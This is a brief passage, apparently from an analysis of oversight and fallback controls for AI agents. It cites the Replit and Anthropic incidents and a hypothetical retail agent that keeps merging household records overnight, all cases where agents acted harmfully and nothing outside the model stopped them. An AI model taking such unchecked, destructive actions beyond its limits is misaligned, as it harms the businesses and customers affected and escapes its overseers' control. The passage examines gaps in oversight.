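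In the Replit and Anthropic incidents, no person or fallback procedure received control before the harm, so they don't fit any row of the table. The agents had enough authority to act, and nothing outside the model stopped them. A retailer that trains its clerks, staffs its queue and tests its rollback script could still have an agent that merges households all night because no rule requires it to stop.
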